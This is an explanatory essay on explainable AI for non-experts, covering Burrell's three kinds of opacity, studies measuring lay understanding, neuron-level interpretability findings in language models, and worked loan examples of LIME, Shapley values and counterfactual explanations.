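# Making machine learning understandable to non-experts: opacity, simplified explanations and interfaces

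## What it means for a non-expert to understand a learned model

Machine learning is a way of building computer systems that derive their rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Banks use it to score loan applicants, employers to rank job candidates, and hospitals to estimate patients' risks. Chatbots are also built with it. Most people who use these systems or are subject to their decisions are non-experts, or lay users, meaning they have no training in machine learning. They get a score or a piece of advice without knowing how or why the system produced it. Researchers call this condition opacity, and the field that tries to reduce it is called explainable AI, or XAI.

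What makes a learned model understandable depends on who is asking and what they plan to do with the answer. Both are easier to discuss using an actual model as an example.

### How training works

Google's *Linear regression*, a lesson from the company's machine-learning course, builds about the smallest model there is. The task is to predict how many miles per gallon a car will get from how heavy it is. The examples are seven cars: one of 3,500 pounds that gets 18 miles per gallon, one of 4,420 pounds that gets 14, one of 2,370 pounds that gets 24, and four more. Heaviness is the only feature here, a feature being one measured property of a case that a model takes as input. The model itself is a formula:

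predicted miles per gallon = b + w × (heaviness in thousands of pounds)

The number w, called a weight (unrelated to the car's weight), sets how strongly the feature raises or lowers the output. The number b, called the bias, is the line's value when the feature is zero.

Training is the search for good values of w and b. A program starts with some values, predicts the mileage of each of the seven cars, measures the error, and adjusts both values slightly to reduce it. It repeats these steps until further changes make no real difference. For these cars, the best line has b at 34 and w at −4.6. The values then stay fixed, and the formula can be used to predict the mileage of new cars. For a 4,000-pound car, it predicts 34 − 4.6 × 4, or 15.6 miles per gallon. Some predictions are less accurate than others. One of the seven cars weighs 3,690 pounds and gets 15 miles per gallon, but the formula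 predicts 17. The program calculated −4.6 from these seven cars without anyone choosing it, and seven other cars would have produced a different number.

Anyone with a pencil can follow this calculation from start to finish, so the model is interpretable. It would still be interpretable if we added engine size, horsepower and a few other features, each with its own weight. The neural networks behind image recognition and chatbots chain many such steps together, with the results of one becoming the inputs of the next, and the largest have many billions of weights. A weight deep inside such a network no longer corresponds to any property a person could name. A black-box model is one that is too complex for people to follow from input to output, or that its owner keeps hidden.

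Few people outside the field picture a learned model this way. The education scholar Punya Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reanalysed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults. Asked how AI systems learn to write, 39% correctly answered that they read huge amounts of text, while a third thought programmers had written down rules for writing. Asked what a chatbot does when it responds, 28% correctly chose guessing the next words from learned patterns, and 45% chose looking up the exact answer in a database. Some chatbots do look things up on the web, so the database answer is a little less wrong than the scoring allows. Regular users did no better on this question, with 27% answering correctly, so frequent use does not seem to teach people how a system works. Mishra suspects that people who believe in the database will trust the answers too much, which is plausible,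 but the survey did not test it.

### Who wants to understand, and what for

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, use a hiring case to show how people differ in what they need to understand about a system. A company's system ranks applicants from their résumés and test results, and a manager uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. April, a rejected applicant, wants to know why she was turned down and whether her sex or another protected attribute counted against her. If she plans to apply again, she also wants to know what to put in her application. The manager, who is accountable for the choice, needs to know how the system generally uses information about applicants. An outside auditor cares little about April's case but wants to know whether the rankings are fair across groups and will stay fair. A job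 consultant deciding where to send clients only needs to predict correctly how the system will rank them.

The same person can want to understand different things about a model at different times. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the example of a doctor with a risk-assessment tool, who wants an overview of the system when starting to use it and the reasoning behind a patient's score when treating that patient. A citizen judging a public system, such as a model that picks households for benefit-fraud checks, may never receive an output from it but still has to decide whether it deserves trust.

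A non-expert may want to predict a system's behavior, catch its errors, contest a decision, change their own result, or decide whether to trust the system at all. One document will rarely serve all of these purposes. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that regulators and auditors may demand a formality that conflicts with the simplicity end users want. People subject to decisions have had the least attention. According to *Information That Matters* (2024), research has not explored their needs in depth, and current explanations rarely meet those needs.

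Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that a system needs no explanation if its mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem and tested the system thoroughly enough to trust it. They give the sorting of mail by postal code as an example. People need an explanation when designers cannot fully specify what they want from the system. For instance, a lender may want a fair model but have no formula that captures fairness.

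### Transparency, explanation and understanding

Transparency, explanation and understanding are different things, though writers on the subject often treat them as the same. Transparency means that somebody has disclosed something, such as the code, the training data or the weights. An explanation gives a reason for an output or an account of how the model works. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) draws this distinction between a passive characteristic of a model, how much sense it makes to an observer, and an action somebody takes to clarify it. Understanding is a change in the person, who can now do something they could not before.

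The car model shows how much transparency, explanation and understanding can differ. Publishing the numbers 34 and −4.6 is transparency. Telling a driver "your car scored badly because it is heavy" is an explanation. The driver understands the model, at least for one purpose, when they can work out that a car 500 pounds lighter would score 2.3 miles per gallon higher. Disclosure does not give everyone that understanding. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) compares it to watching an object fall off a table. Anyone watching can see the fall, but what they make of it depends on how much physics they know.

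Speith and colleagues propose tying understanding to ability, as they found philosophers, psychologists and educators had all done. Their list starts with recognising what an output refers to, judging whether it is adequate, predicting the next output and intervening to change it, and ends with explaining the system and designing one like it. This approach is practical because researchers can test an ability and match it to an aim. April, for example, needs to judge whether her rejection was fair, but she doesn't need to be able to build the ranking system. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) distinguishes comprehension ("knowing that") from enabledness ("knowing how" to do or decide something) and treats both as matters of degree.

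A fair objection to the abilities view is that a person can perform a task without understanding it. Someone who has never seen a car can multiply by −4.6 and subtract. The objection may not matter much for a lay user's purposes, but it does mean that a good score on one test is evidence of only one ability.

### How researchers measure it

The most common test of understanding measures simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output for a new case. Doshi-Velez and Kim described two versions. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to say what change to the input would produce a different one, which is close to what a rejected applicant wants to know.

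Predicting a model's output "whether or not that output is true" means predicting its mistakes too. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) tested this with 200 people and a simple program that labels restaurant reviews positive or negative by adding up scores for the words. The program rated "Average food at best" and "Wasn't good..." as positive. To predict its labels, people had to set aside their own reading of a sentence and learn the program's quirks from 20 examples, half of which the program had labelled wrongly.

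Predicting what a model will do is therefore a different skill from judging whether it is right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a separate measure for judging correctness, called verifiability, which is whether the reasons given with an answer help a user tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Studies with people are also hard to run on a large scale, so some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that these models can bypass the explanation they are supposed to be testing.

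An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computes, and researchers can measure it without human participants. One method removes or alters features in the order the explanation ranks their importance, then checks whether the model's predictions worsen as expected. Another uses artificial data in which the experimenter has planted the decisive feature, and measures how much of the area highlighted by the explanation falls on that feature. The two methods can give different results for the same explanation.

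In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the planted-feature method to test whether people understand a model better when its explanation is more faithful. They showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, according to whether a peak or a valley lay hidden at one spot. A coloured overlay covered that spot exactly for one group, and was shifted sideways to cover only 85%, 70% or 55% of it for the others. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, people predicted the AI's answer for 20 more curves. They averaged 69% correct with the exact overlay, 62.5% at 85%, 54% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%, where chance was 50%. The results were too uncertain to tell whether the top two groups differed. Faithfulness clearly mattered, but many people stayed near chance even with the exact overlay. Of the 23 people in that group who got at least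 80% right, only 12 could name the pattern the AI used. The study had no group without an overlay, so it cannot show whether a poor overlay is worse than none.

All of these prediction scores measure objective understanding, which is how well people do when tested. Perceived understanding is how well people say they understand, and researchers measure it with questionnaires. The one that Schuff and colleagues built asks people to rate six statements from 1 to 7, among them "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." In their restaurant-review experiment, the ratings had almost no correlation (0.05) with how well people actually predicted the system. Showing word scores as a heatmap instead of a bar chart raised the ratings but did not change the predictions. When the researchers added random noise to the program, people predicted it less well, yet their ratings stayed the same.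 A fuller statistical analysis that also allowed for trust, time spent and other factors did find that higher ratings went with somewhat better predictions. Still, a high rating does not prove that a user understands the model. Baer and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the two groups that predicted barely better than a coin flip, where 40% and 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

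Overreliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting its advice when it is right. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives an example of overreliance in which a doctor accepts a mistaken AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. Both are behaviours, and in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) insist on separating them from trust, which is an attitude, since people can distrust a system and still have to use it. In most of the 22 experiments they reviewed, people decided in more than one step, so researchers could compare their choices before and after the advice. The important measures are how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. Overall agreement or accuracy can mislead, because a person who accepts everything from a system that is right nine times in ten will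 score 90% while also accepting all of its errors.

### Complete accounts and graspable ones

No questionnaire will remove the conflict between making an explanation of a large model complete and making it easy to understand. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, follow earlier surveys in requiring an explanation to describe the model's behaviour accurately and in full, and to be easy for a human to understand. For the car formula, one line meets both requirements. For a network with a billion weights, a person reading one weight per second would need more than thirty years and would end up with only a list. A complete account of such a network is too long to understand, so any account a person can understand must leave something out. April can use a sentence that names the two or three features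 that counted most in her ranking, but it may omit the one responsible for her low rank, and she cannot check.

People have responded to this difficulty in five ways. Jenna Burrell argued in 2016 that some opacity remains even when the code is open and the reader is trained. Defenders of post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for an output after the model produces it, reply that a simpler model can stand in for the complex one well enough to be useful. Others would replace black-box models with ones that people can read, at least where the stakes are high. A fourth group puts an abstraction layer between the person and the model, a simplified display or set of controls that represents the inner workings and hides the details. A fifth would test what systems do instead of trying to explain how they work.

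They disagree on four questions. Does showing people more of a model help them predict its behavior and catch its mistakes? Do people who feel they understand a system rely on it more wisely? Can the reasoning a language model writes before its answer explain that answer? And can people use the explanations they get to contest or change a decision?

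## Burrell's three kinds of opacity and her case that explanations run out

*How the machine "thinks"*, a 2016 paper by the information scholar Jenna Burrell, is about software that classifies and ranks, such as spam filters, fraud detection, credit scoring and search engines. Burrell argued that three things can make such software opaque to the people it affects. The owner may keep the system secret, the person may lack the training to read it, or the system may work in a way that does not fit human reasoning. In the third case, neither disclosure nor training will be enough. Burrell thought reformers had to know which reason applied before they chose a remedy, since publishing code does not help someone who cannot read it.

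### Secrecy and technical illiteracy

Two ordinary reasons companies keep their methods secret are to protect them from competitors and to stop people from gaming the system. A spammer who knew exactly how a filter worked could write messages that get past it, so some secrecy protects the people who use the filter.

The law professor Frank Pasquale was less charitable in *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book about search engines, finance and the scoring of people's reputations. Pasquale suspected that some firms keep their methods obscure to avoid or confuse regulators, and described opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility". If that is right, the law can remedy it by making firms open their code. Where publishing the code would help cheats, a trusted auditor could read it in confidence. Burrell lists these remedies for secrecy and adds open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect.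 One of her examples is the spam filter SpamAssassin, whose code is open to spammers too.

Calling this opacity "remediable" assumes that a competent reader with access to the code would find the problem in it. Sometimes they would, for example if a programmer had written a rule raising the interest rate for certain neighbourhoods. Learned models are harder to audit because most of what matters is in the weights, like the −4.6 in the mileage formula, rather than in the code. An auditor also needs the weights and must be able to interpret them.

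Most people could not read the code or the weights, because reading and writing code is a specialist skill and programming languages demand an exactness that ordinary language does not. Burrell's remedy for this kind of opacity is to educate both the general public and groups such as journalists, who could examine algorithms on the public's behalf. Judging by Mishra's survey of how American adults think chatbots work, the public has a lot to learn. Training journalists seems quicker, since a newspaper needs only one reporter who can analyze a model.

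### Twenty-five nodes that match no strokes

The kind of opacity that interested Burrell most would remain even after full disclosure to a trained reader. She traced it to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation". Each feature adds a dimension, and a useful model may have thousands. Training searches for the weights that produce the fewest errors, whether or not they mean anything to a person. The code may be short and clear, and a patient person could look through the data, but the model they produce together is still hard to understand. Burrell also held that a model simple enough to follow almost completely is unlikely to be much use in practice, a claim that defenders of interpretable models dispute.

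Her first example is a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 8 by 8 pixels, so the network's input is 64 numbers, one for the darkness of each pixel. These go to a hidden layer of 25 nodes. Each node multiplies every pixel's number by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on a single number that depends on the total. This step alone uses 1,600 weights, 64 for each node. The last layer combines the 25 numbers into a score for each digit, and the digit with the highest score is the answer.

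A hidden node has one weight per pixel, so its weights can be drawn as a small picture, with lighter squares for larger values and darker squares for smaller ones. In the 25 pictures, Burrell found patches of light and dark that don't match any strokes a person would name. A person asked to divide up the job of reading digits might instead have one node detect a horizontal bar, another a closed loop and another a diagonal line.

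Training the same network again produces different weights, because training starts from random values. What a node responds to therefore depends partly on chance and partly on what digits look like. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because different weights can carry out the same method. If two hidden nodes swap places and take all their weights with them, the network's answers stay the same. Still, anyone who had worked out what each node did after one training run would have to start again after the next.

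Burrell grants that human character recognition is opaque too. People recognise a 3 without being able to say how. If pressed, they may mention two curves, but they recognised the digit first. Her example therefore shows only that the network's steps do not match the account people would give of reading a digit, and that account may not describe what happens in their heads either. The opacity also does little harm here, since sorting mail by postal code is Doshi-Velez and Kim's example of a task that needs no explanation. Burrell's other example is a task for which people can give reasons.

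### Adding up a spam score

The spam filter is a simpler kind of model with no hidden layer. Training on emails that people had already labelled gave it one weight for each of 1,899 words. The filter adds up the weights of those words that appear in a new email and classifies the email as spam if the total passes a threshold. It ignores word order and cuts words down to their stems, so "please" becomes "pleas".

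Burrell reports weights for individual words. Here is how the total builds up for an email containing four of them.

| Word | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| our | 0.500810 | 0.500810 |
| visit | 0.369730 | 0.870540 |
| pleas | 0.259571 | 1.130111 |
| Nigeria | −0.001861 | 1.128250 |

A person who knows the scam in which a stranger in Nigeria needs help moving a fortune would probably notice the country's name first. In the filter, "Nigeria" counts very slightly against an email being spam, while "please" counts about 139 times as strongly towards it. Burrell tried a scam email of this sort on the filter, which labelled it spam. After she removed the references to money and the word "please", the filter labelled it as not spam. Removing the references to money might also make a human reader less suspicious, but removing "please" would be unlikely to.

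Burrell does not report the threshold, so we can't tell from the table whether those four words would be enough to classify an email as spam. An ordinary email also contains many more of the 1,899 words, most of which have small weights. Fifty words with a weight of 0.02 each would add 1.0 to the total, more than "our" and "visit" combined, and another fifty at −0.02 would cancel them out. There may therefore be no single word that decided how an email was classified.

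### Why she distrusts short explanations

At the time, Gmail gave users a one-line reason for each email in the spam folder, for example that it contained content typical of spam. A designer could go further and list the ten words that counted most against the email. Burrell argues that both kinds of explanation give users an incomplete understanding at best, and may falsely reassure them.

The charge of incompleteness is correct, since a list of the ten heaviest words would omit all fifty of the small ones in the example above, even if they had decided the result. How much a list omits varies from email to email. With a filter like this one, a designer could calculate what share of the total came from the ten words and print it beside them. If the share were 95%, few users would have reason to complain.

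Someone who sees "dollar" and "guarantee" on the list may be falsely reassured, concluding that the filter judges emails much as they would. Burrell did not test this on users, but the restaurant-review experiment by Schuff and colleagues gives it some support, since a heatmap of word scores raised people's confidence without improving their predictions.

Burrell offers ways to limit the damage from this mismatch, but no cure for it. They are to keep machine learning out of certain critical areas altogether, to simplify the model by discarding features that contribute little, and to audit the system by testing its outputs for discrimination. She expects that any real application will need some combination of regulation, audits, open alternatives and education. Lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists would work this out together, and the affected public would point out harms that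 the experts had missed.

### What is missing from the spam filter

Burrell's filter is an odd example for an argument about systems that even experts cannot follow, because it is as interpretable as the mileage formula. Anyone with the list of weights could score an email by hand. Each word's contribution is also exact. Deleting every "please" lowers the total by 0.259571 whatever else the email contains. A list of contributions is therefore a perfectly faithful explanation of the score, and producing it requires no separate method.

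A reader can see everything the filter does and still not know why "our" should count against an email. The word's weight shows that it helped to separate spam from other mail in the training examples. Perhaps advertisers like to write about "our products", but nothing in the filter refers to advertisers. If a person distrusts an email because a stranger is offering a fortune, someone else can dispute that reason, for instance by showing that the stranger is a lawyer handling a relative's estate. The weight for "our", 0.500810, can't be disputed in this way, and people can only check whether it leads to mistakes.

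Even an exact contribution is easy to misread. When two words nearly always appear together, training can split the weight between them, so each looks less important than the pair is. This may have happened to "Nigeria" if other words in the same scam emails already helped identify them. The −0.001861 is what the word adds after all the other words are taken into account, but a lay reader would naturally take it as a measure of how suspicious the word is by itself.

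Burrell's mismatch therefore involves two problems. A model may have too many terms for a person to keep in mind, and those terms may not correspond to reasons. Her remedy of discarding weak features helps only with the first problem, since a spam filter cut down to twenty words would still have "our" near the top of its list.

Whether missing reasons matter depends on what the person wants to do. The sender of a wrongly blocked newsletter wants it delivered, and the weights are ideal for that because they show exactly which words to cut. The weights would be less useful to April, the rejected job applicant in Speith and colleagues' example. If a linear model had ranked her, she could learn from the weights whether her sex was a feature, but not whether another feature was a proxy for it or whether the features that lowered her ranking had anything to do with the job.

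### Fazi's claim that there may be nothing to translate

Fazi (2021) gives a more radical account in *Beyond Human*, a philosophical article that takes up Burrell's three kinds of opacity and calls the mismatch the most conceptually challenging. While Burrell describes a poor fit between two styles of working, Fazi argues that the abstractions formed by people and by neural networks are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common standard for comparing them.

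Fazi also uses handwriting as the main example. A person may recognise a zero because it resembles an upright oval. A network trained on thousands of scanned zeros detects complex patterns of lighter and darker pixels, expressed as tables of numbers, and Fazi holds that no human would or could have arrived at those patterns. Fazi argues that communicating an abstraction requires some shared experience, which people and machines don't have. Fazi takes the word "incommensurable" from the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who used it in 1962 for successive scientific theories whose terms have no equivalents in each other.

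Fazi draws on the statistician Leo Breiman to explain why machine learning would go this way. Traditional statisticians try to describe how the world produces the data, so they want models they can read. People in machine learning mostly want accurate predictions, and a model built for that purpose doesn't have to describe anything. Fazi's target is research such as the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the American military research agency, which aimed to pair more readable models with interfaces for the people who use them. Fazi treats explaining an AI system to its users as an attempt at translation, and the article ends with the possibility that researchers who open the black box will find nothing to translate, because a human representation of its contents was never possible.

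If Fazi is right, the simplified explanations that Burrell called incomplete have a worse problem, because no complete version exists. Fazi's article is more cautious than its ending suggests, however. Fazi follows Kuhn in separating translation from interpretation. Someone can come to understand a term that has no equivalent in their own language by learning how its speakers use it. Incommensurability also makes comparison harder but not impossible. People may therefore still be able to learn what the parts of a network do, even where no everyday word fits.

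The premise about shared experience is the weakest step. Fazi opens with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so their training data is full of the categories people use. Researchers can look inside a model to check whether it has ended up with similar categories.

### What researchers have found inside language models

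Language models have hidden nodes like those in Burrell's digit recogniser, and researchers usually call them neurons. For years most specialists believed that individual neurons were nearly impossible to interpret. The best-known example was a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Many researchers therefore stopped interpreting neurons directly and trained a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to represent the network's activity as a larger set of features that are easier to interpret.

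Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged this view. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, and had helped find some of the original evidence for mixed neurons. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts the two directions separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these directions had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and between 2% and 4% remained unexplained. An automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most lenient measure. That study used an older model, weaker tools and a different standard, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much progress has been made.

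On this account, much of what looked like a jumble of meanings was one meaning that had broadened. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result would think the neuron detected two unrelated things. The cat-and-car neuron may also have a simple explanation. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it responded to a V shape that cats and cars share.

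Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on how weak a response the researcher counts and on what counts as one thing. Other work gives the hypothesis some support, though. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) that describing a model's work takes about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features, which removes one reason for needing the autoencoder.

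In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, produced in November through Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 fires in answers about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, but an automatic description of what makes the neuron fire did not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Individual facts were usually spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons stood for something related to the fact.

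Burrell judged her 25 nodes by the pixels that activated them, but in the "John" case, looking at what activated a neuron turned out to be misleading. Her nodes might look less arbitrary to someone who also studied how each one shifts the scores of the ten digits. Findings about language models cannot settle what her nodes were doing, because her network had a single small hidden layer and learned from pixels. But they do weaken the general lesson that readers might take from her example. They also count against Fazi's suggestion that a network's contents have no human counterpart, since anyone can understand the description "makes the word John more likely".

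Some specialists are unconvinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because researchers could know the main function of most neurons and still understand very little about how they work together.

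### Readable to whom

Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came closest to testing whether descriptions of neurons are any good. AI agents experimented on neurons in another Qwen model and wrote a short description of each. An AI judge then used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison was with random text. That is a fairly easy comparison, since a neuron for Colorado will rarely fire on a random passage. The result also does not show how well a person would do using the descriptions. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

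A lay reader could probably understand most such descriptions one at a time, but the number of them is a problem. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity at each step and raise the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, which suggests that its predictions depend mostly on a small part of the network. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token (a word or piece of a word) to keep the increase in error within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more neurons.

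Someone who read all 286,000 descriptions would have accounted for only one token. This is the same problem as with the spam filter, on a much larger scale. Every term has a plain English label, but there are far too many to take in. Researchers can cope by grouping neurons, tracing the paths between them and running experiments to see which ones matter for a particular answer. That takes training and software, so a lay person given the labels would still face what Burrell called technical illiteracy.

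Secrecy also remains a problem. Goodfire, inneratom-ai and the Anthropic fellows could do these studies because the developers of Qwen, Gemma and Llama let anyone download the weights. A rejected borrower has no such access to a bank's private scoring model, and Pasquale's complaint applies to that model as much as it did to such models in 2015.

Even a company that owns the models may no longer have complete understanding as its main goal. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into readable parts, but had shifted substantially over the past year towards work with more immediate uses in safety. That work includes investigating why a model misbehaved, and Lindsey lists clear public communication about the causes as a growing need. The public would then learn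 about a model's insides from a report in which experts present a few findings selected from a very large number.

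## The case for explaining a complex model by a simpler one

Many post-hoc methods deal with a model's size by ignoring its internal workings. A researcher feeds a black-box model a range of inputs, records the outputs, and builds a far simpler model that gives similar answers, at least for some cases. People then read the simpler model instead. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Since nobody can read a complex model that way, they propose a separate "explanation model", meaning any interpretable approximation of the original.

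A made-up loan decision shows what gets lost in the approximation. Suppose a bank's model gives each applicant an approval score between 0 and 1, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.55. The model may have thousands of weights, but the applicants here differ only in income and debt. An applicant with low income and high debt scores 0.30. High income alone raises the score to 0.50, low debt alone raises it to 0.40, and both together raise it to 0.80. The two advantages are worth more together, because high income adds 0.20 for a person with high debt and 0.40 for a person with low debt. Nina has both advantages and gets her loan. Tom has high income but also high debt, so he scores 0.50 and the bank turns him down.

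### LIME: a straight line close to one case

A short enough stretch of a winding road is nearly straight. Similarly, a formula as simple as the one for car mileage may match a very complicated model for cases close to Nina's. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this idea to build a method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that it works on any model, because it only needs to run the model and observe its output.

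To explain Nina's score, LIME makes altered copies of her application, here by giving her a low income, high debt or both. It runs the bank's model on each copy and records the score. Then it fits a linear formula to the scores, counting errors more heavily on copies that more closely resemble her real application. The formula is limited to a few features so that a person can read it. Its weights are the explanation, and they show which features raised her score and by roughly how much.

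The result depends on how quickly the influence of a copy fades with distance. Say Nina's own application counts fully, a copy with one change counts half, and the copy with both changes counts a fifth. The best-fitting formula is then

score ≈ 0.20 + 0.34 (if income is high) + 0.24 (if debt is low)

This gives Nina 0.78, close to her real 0.80. If all four cases counted equally, the weight for income would be 0.30, and if the copy with both changes didn't count at all, it would be 0.40. These numbers are all valid, but they describe the model over neighbourhoods of different sizes, and a lay reader who sees only a bar chart can't tell which size the software used.

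A real application has too many possible altered copies of an input to try them all, so LIME draws a random sample. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that LIME's explanations involve uncertainty that users should not overlook. LIME also cannot explain some patterns. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME explains image labels by hiding patches of the picture, but no single patch is responsible for the overall tone.

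The method can be very useful for catching a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to sort online posts into Christianity and atheism, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME showed that it was relying on words like "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, it got only 57.3% right. A version trained without many of these misleading words got 69% of the web pages right. It scored lower on the original test, at 88.6%, so anyone choosing by test accuracy alone would have picked the worse program.

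They also built a deliberately bad classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, and showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 of the students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing the patches LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without the explanations, but the change is large. The students could use the explanation because they already knew that snow has nothing to do with being a wolf. But an applicant who learns that a bank's model gave weight to the age of her oldest account may not know whether that is reasonable.

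### Shapley shares: dividing up the credit

Feature attribution can also start from the game theory problem of how to split the gains of a joint project fairly among the people who worked on it. Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1951. SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's version for machine learning, treats the features as the people and the model's output as the gains.

For Nina, the calculation starts from an applicant with neither advantage and adds hers one at a time. If income is added first, it raises the score from 0.30 to 0.50, and low debt then adds 0.30. If low debt is added first, it raises the score from 0.30 to 0.40, and income then adds 0.40. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the method averages the two. Income gets (0.20 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.30, and low debt gets (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20. These shares add up to 0.50, the difference between the starting score of 0.30 and Nina's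 score of 0.80.

For a model with M features, the general formula is

share of feature i = sum over every set S of the other features of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the score when the model has only those features. The last bracket is what feature i adds to them. The fraction before it is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and with two features it is always one half. Twenty features give more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the shares instead of calculating them exactly. Most models also cannot run with a feature missing. SHAP fills the gap with values from other people's data and averages the results, often assuming that the features are independent. This can produce combinations that real applicants rarely have, such as a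 tiny income and an enormous mortgage.

Lundberg and Lee have a strong argument for this averaging. Among explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley shares meet three conditions: the total matches the model's output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME's formula breaks the first condition, since it gives Nina 0.78.

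The conditions guarantee only that the shares properly account for Nina's own score, not that they will predict anyone else's. A reader could easily mistake 0.30 for what a high income always adds, add it to the starting score, and expect someone with high income alone to get 0.60.

| Applicant | Model's score | LIME's formula for Nina | Nina's Shapley shares read as fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
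| Neither advantage | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Low debt only | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| High income only | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

With a cut-off of 0.55, this reader would tell Tom to expect a loan, but the bank would refuse him. The error comes from the 0.20 that the model adds only when an applicant has both advantages. Shapley's rule gives half of it to income and half to debt. That is a fair division of credit, but it no longer shows that the income half applies only when debt is also low. LIME's formula correctly predicts Tom's refusal, but narrowly. If all four cases had counted equally, it would have given him exactly 0.55 and wrongly predicted approval.

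### Counterfactuals: the nearest case with a different result

A sentence like "With low debt, you would have been approved" is more useful to Tom than a division of credit. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it is true because the model gives 0.80 to an applicant with his income and low debt. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people such statements after every automated decision, favourable or not. They wanted to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change. They argued that none of these aims requires the person to know anything about the model's internal logic.

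Finding a counterfactual is like training in reverse. The weights stay fixed and the program adjusts the input, searching for an altered case x′ that makes the following as small as possible:

λ × (model's output for x′ − wanted output)² + distance between x and x′

The first part penalises outputs that miss the target, and the second penalises moving away from the person's real situation, x. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues measure distance by dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, then adding up the results. This makes a change in income comparable with a change in an exam score. It also favours answers that change only a few features, which are easier to read.

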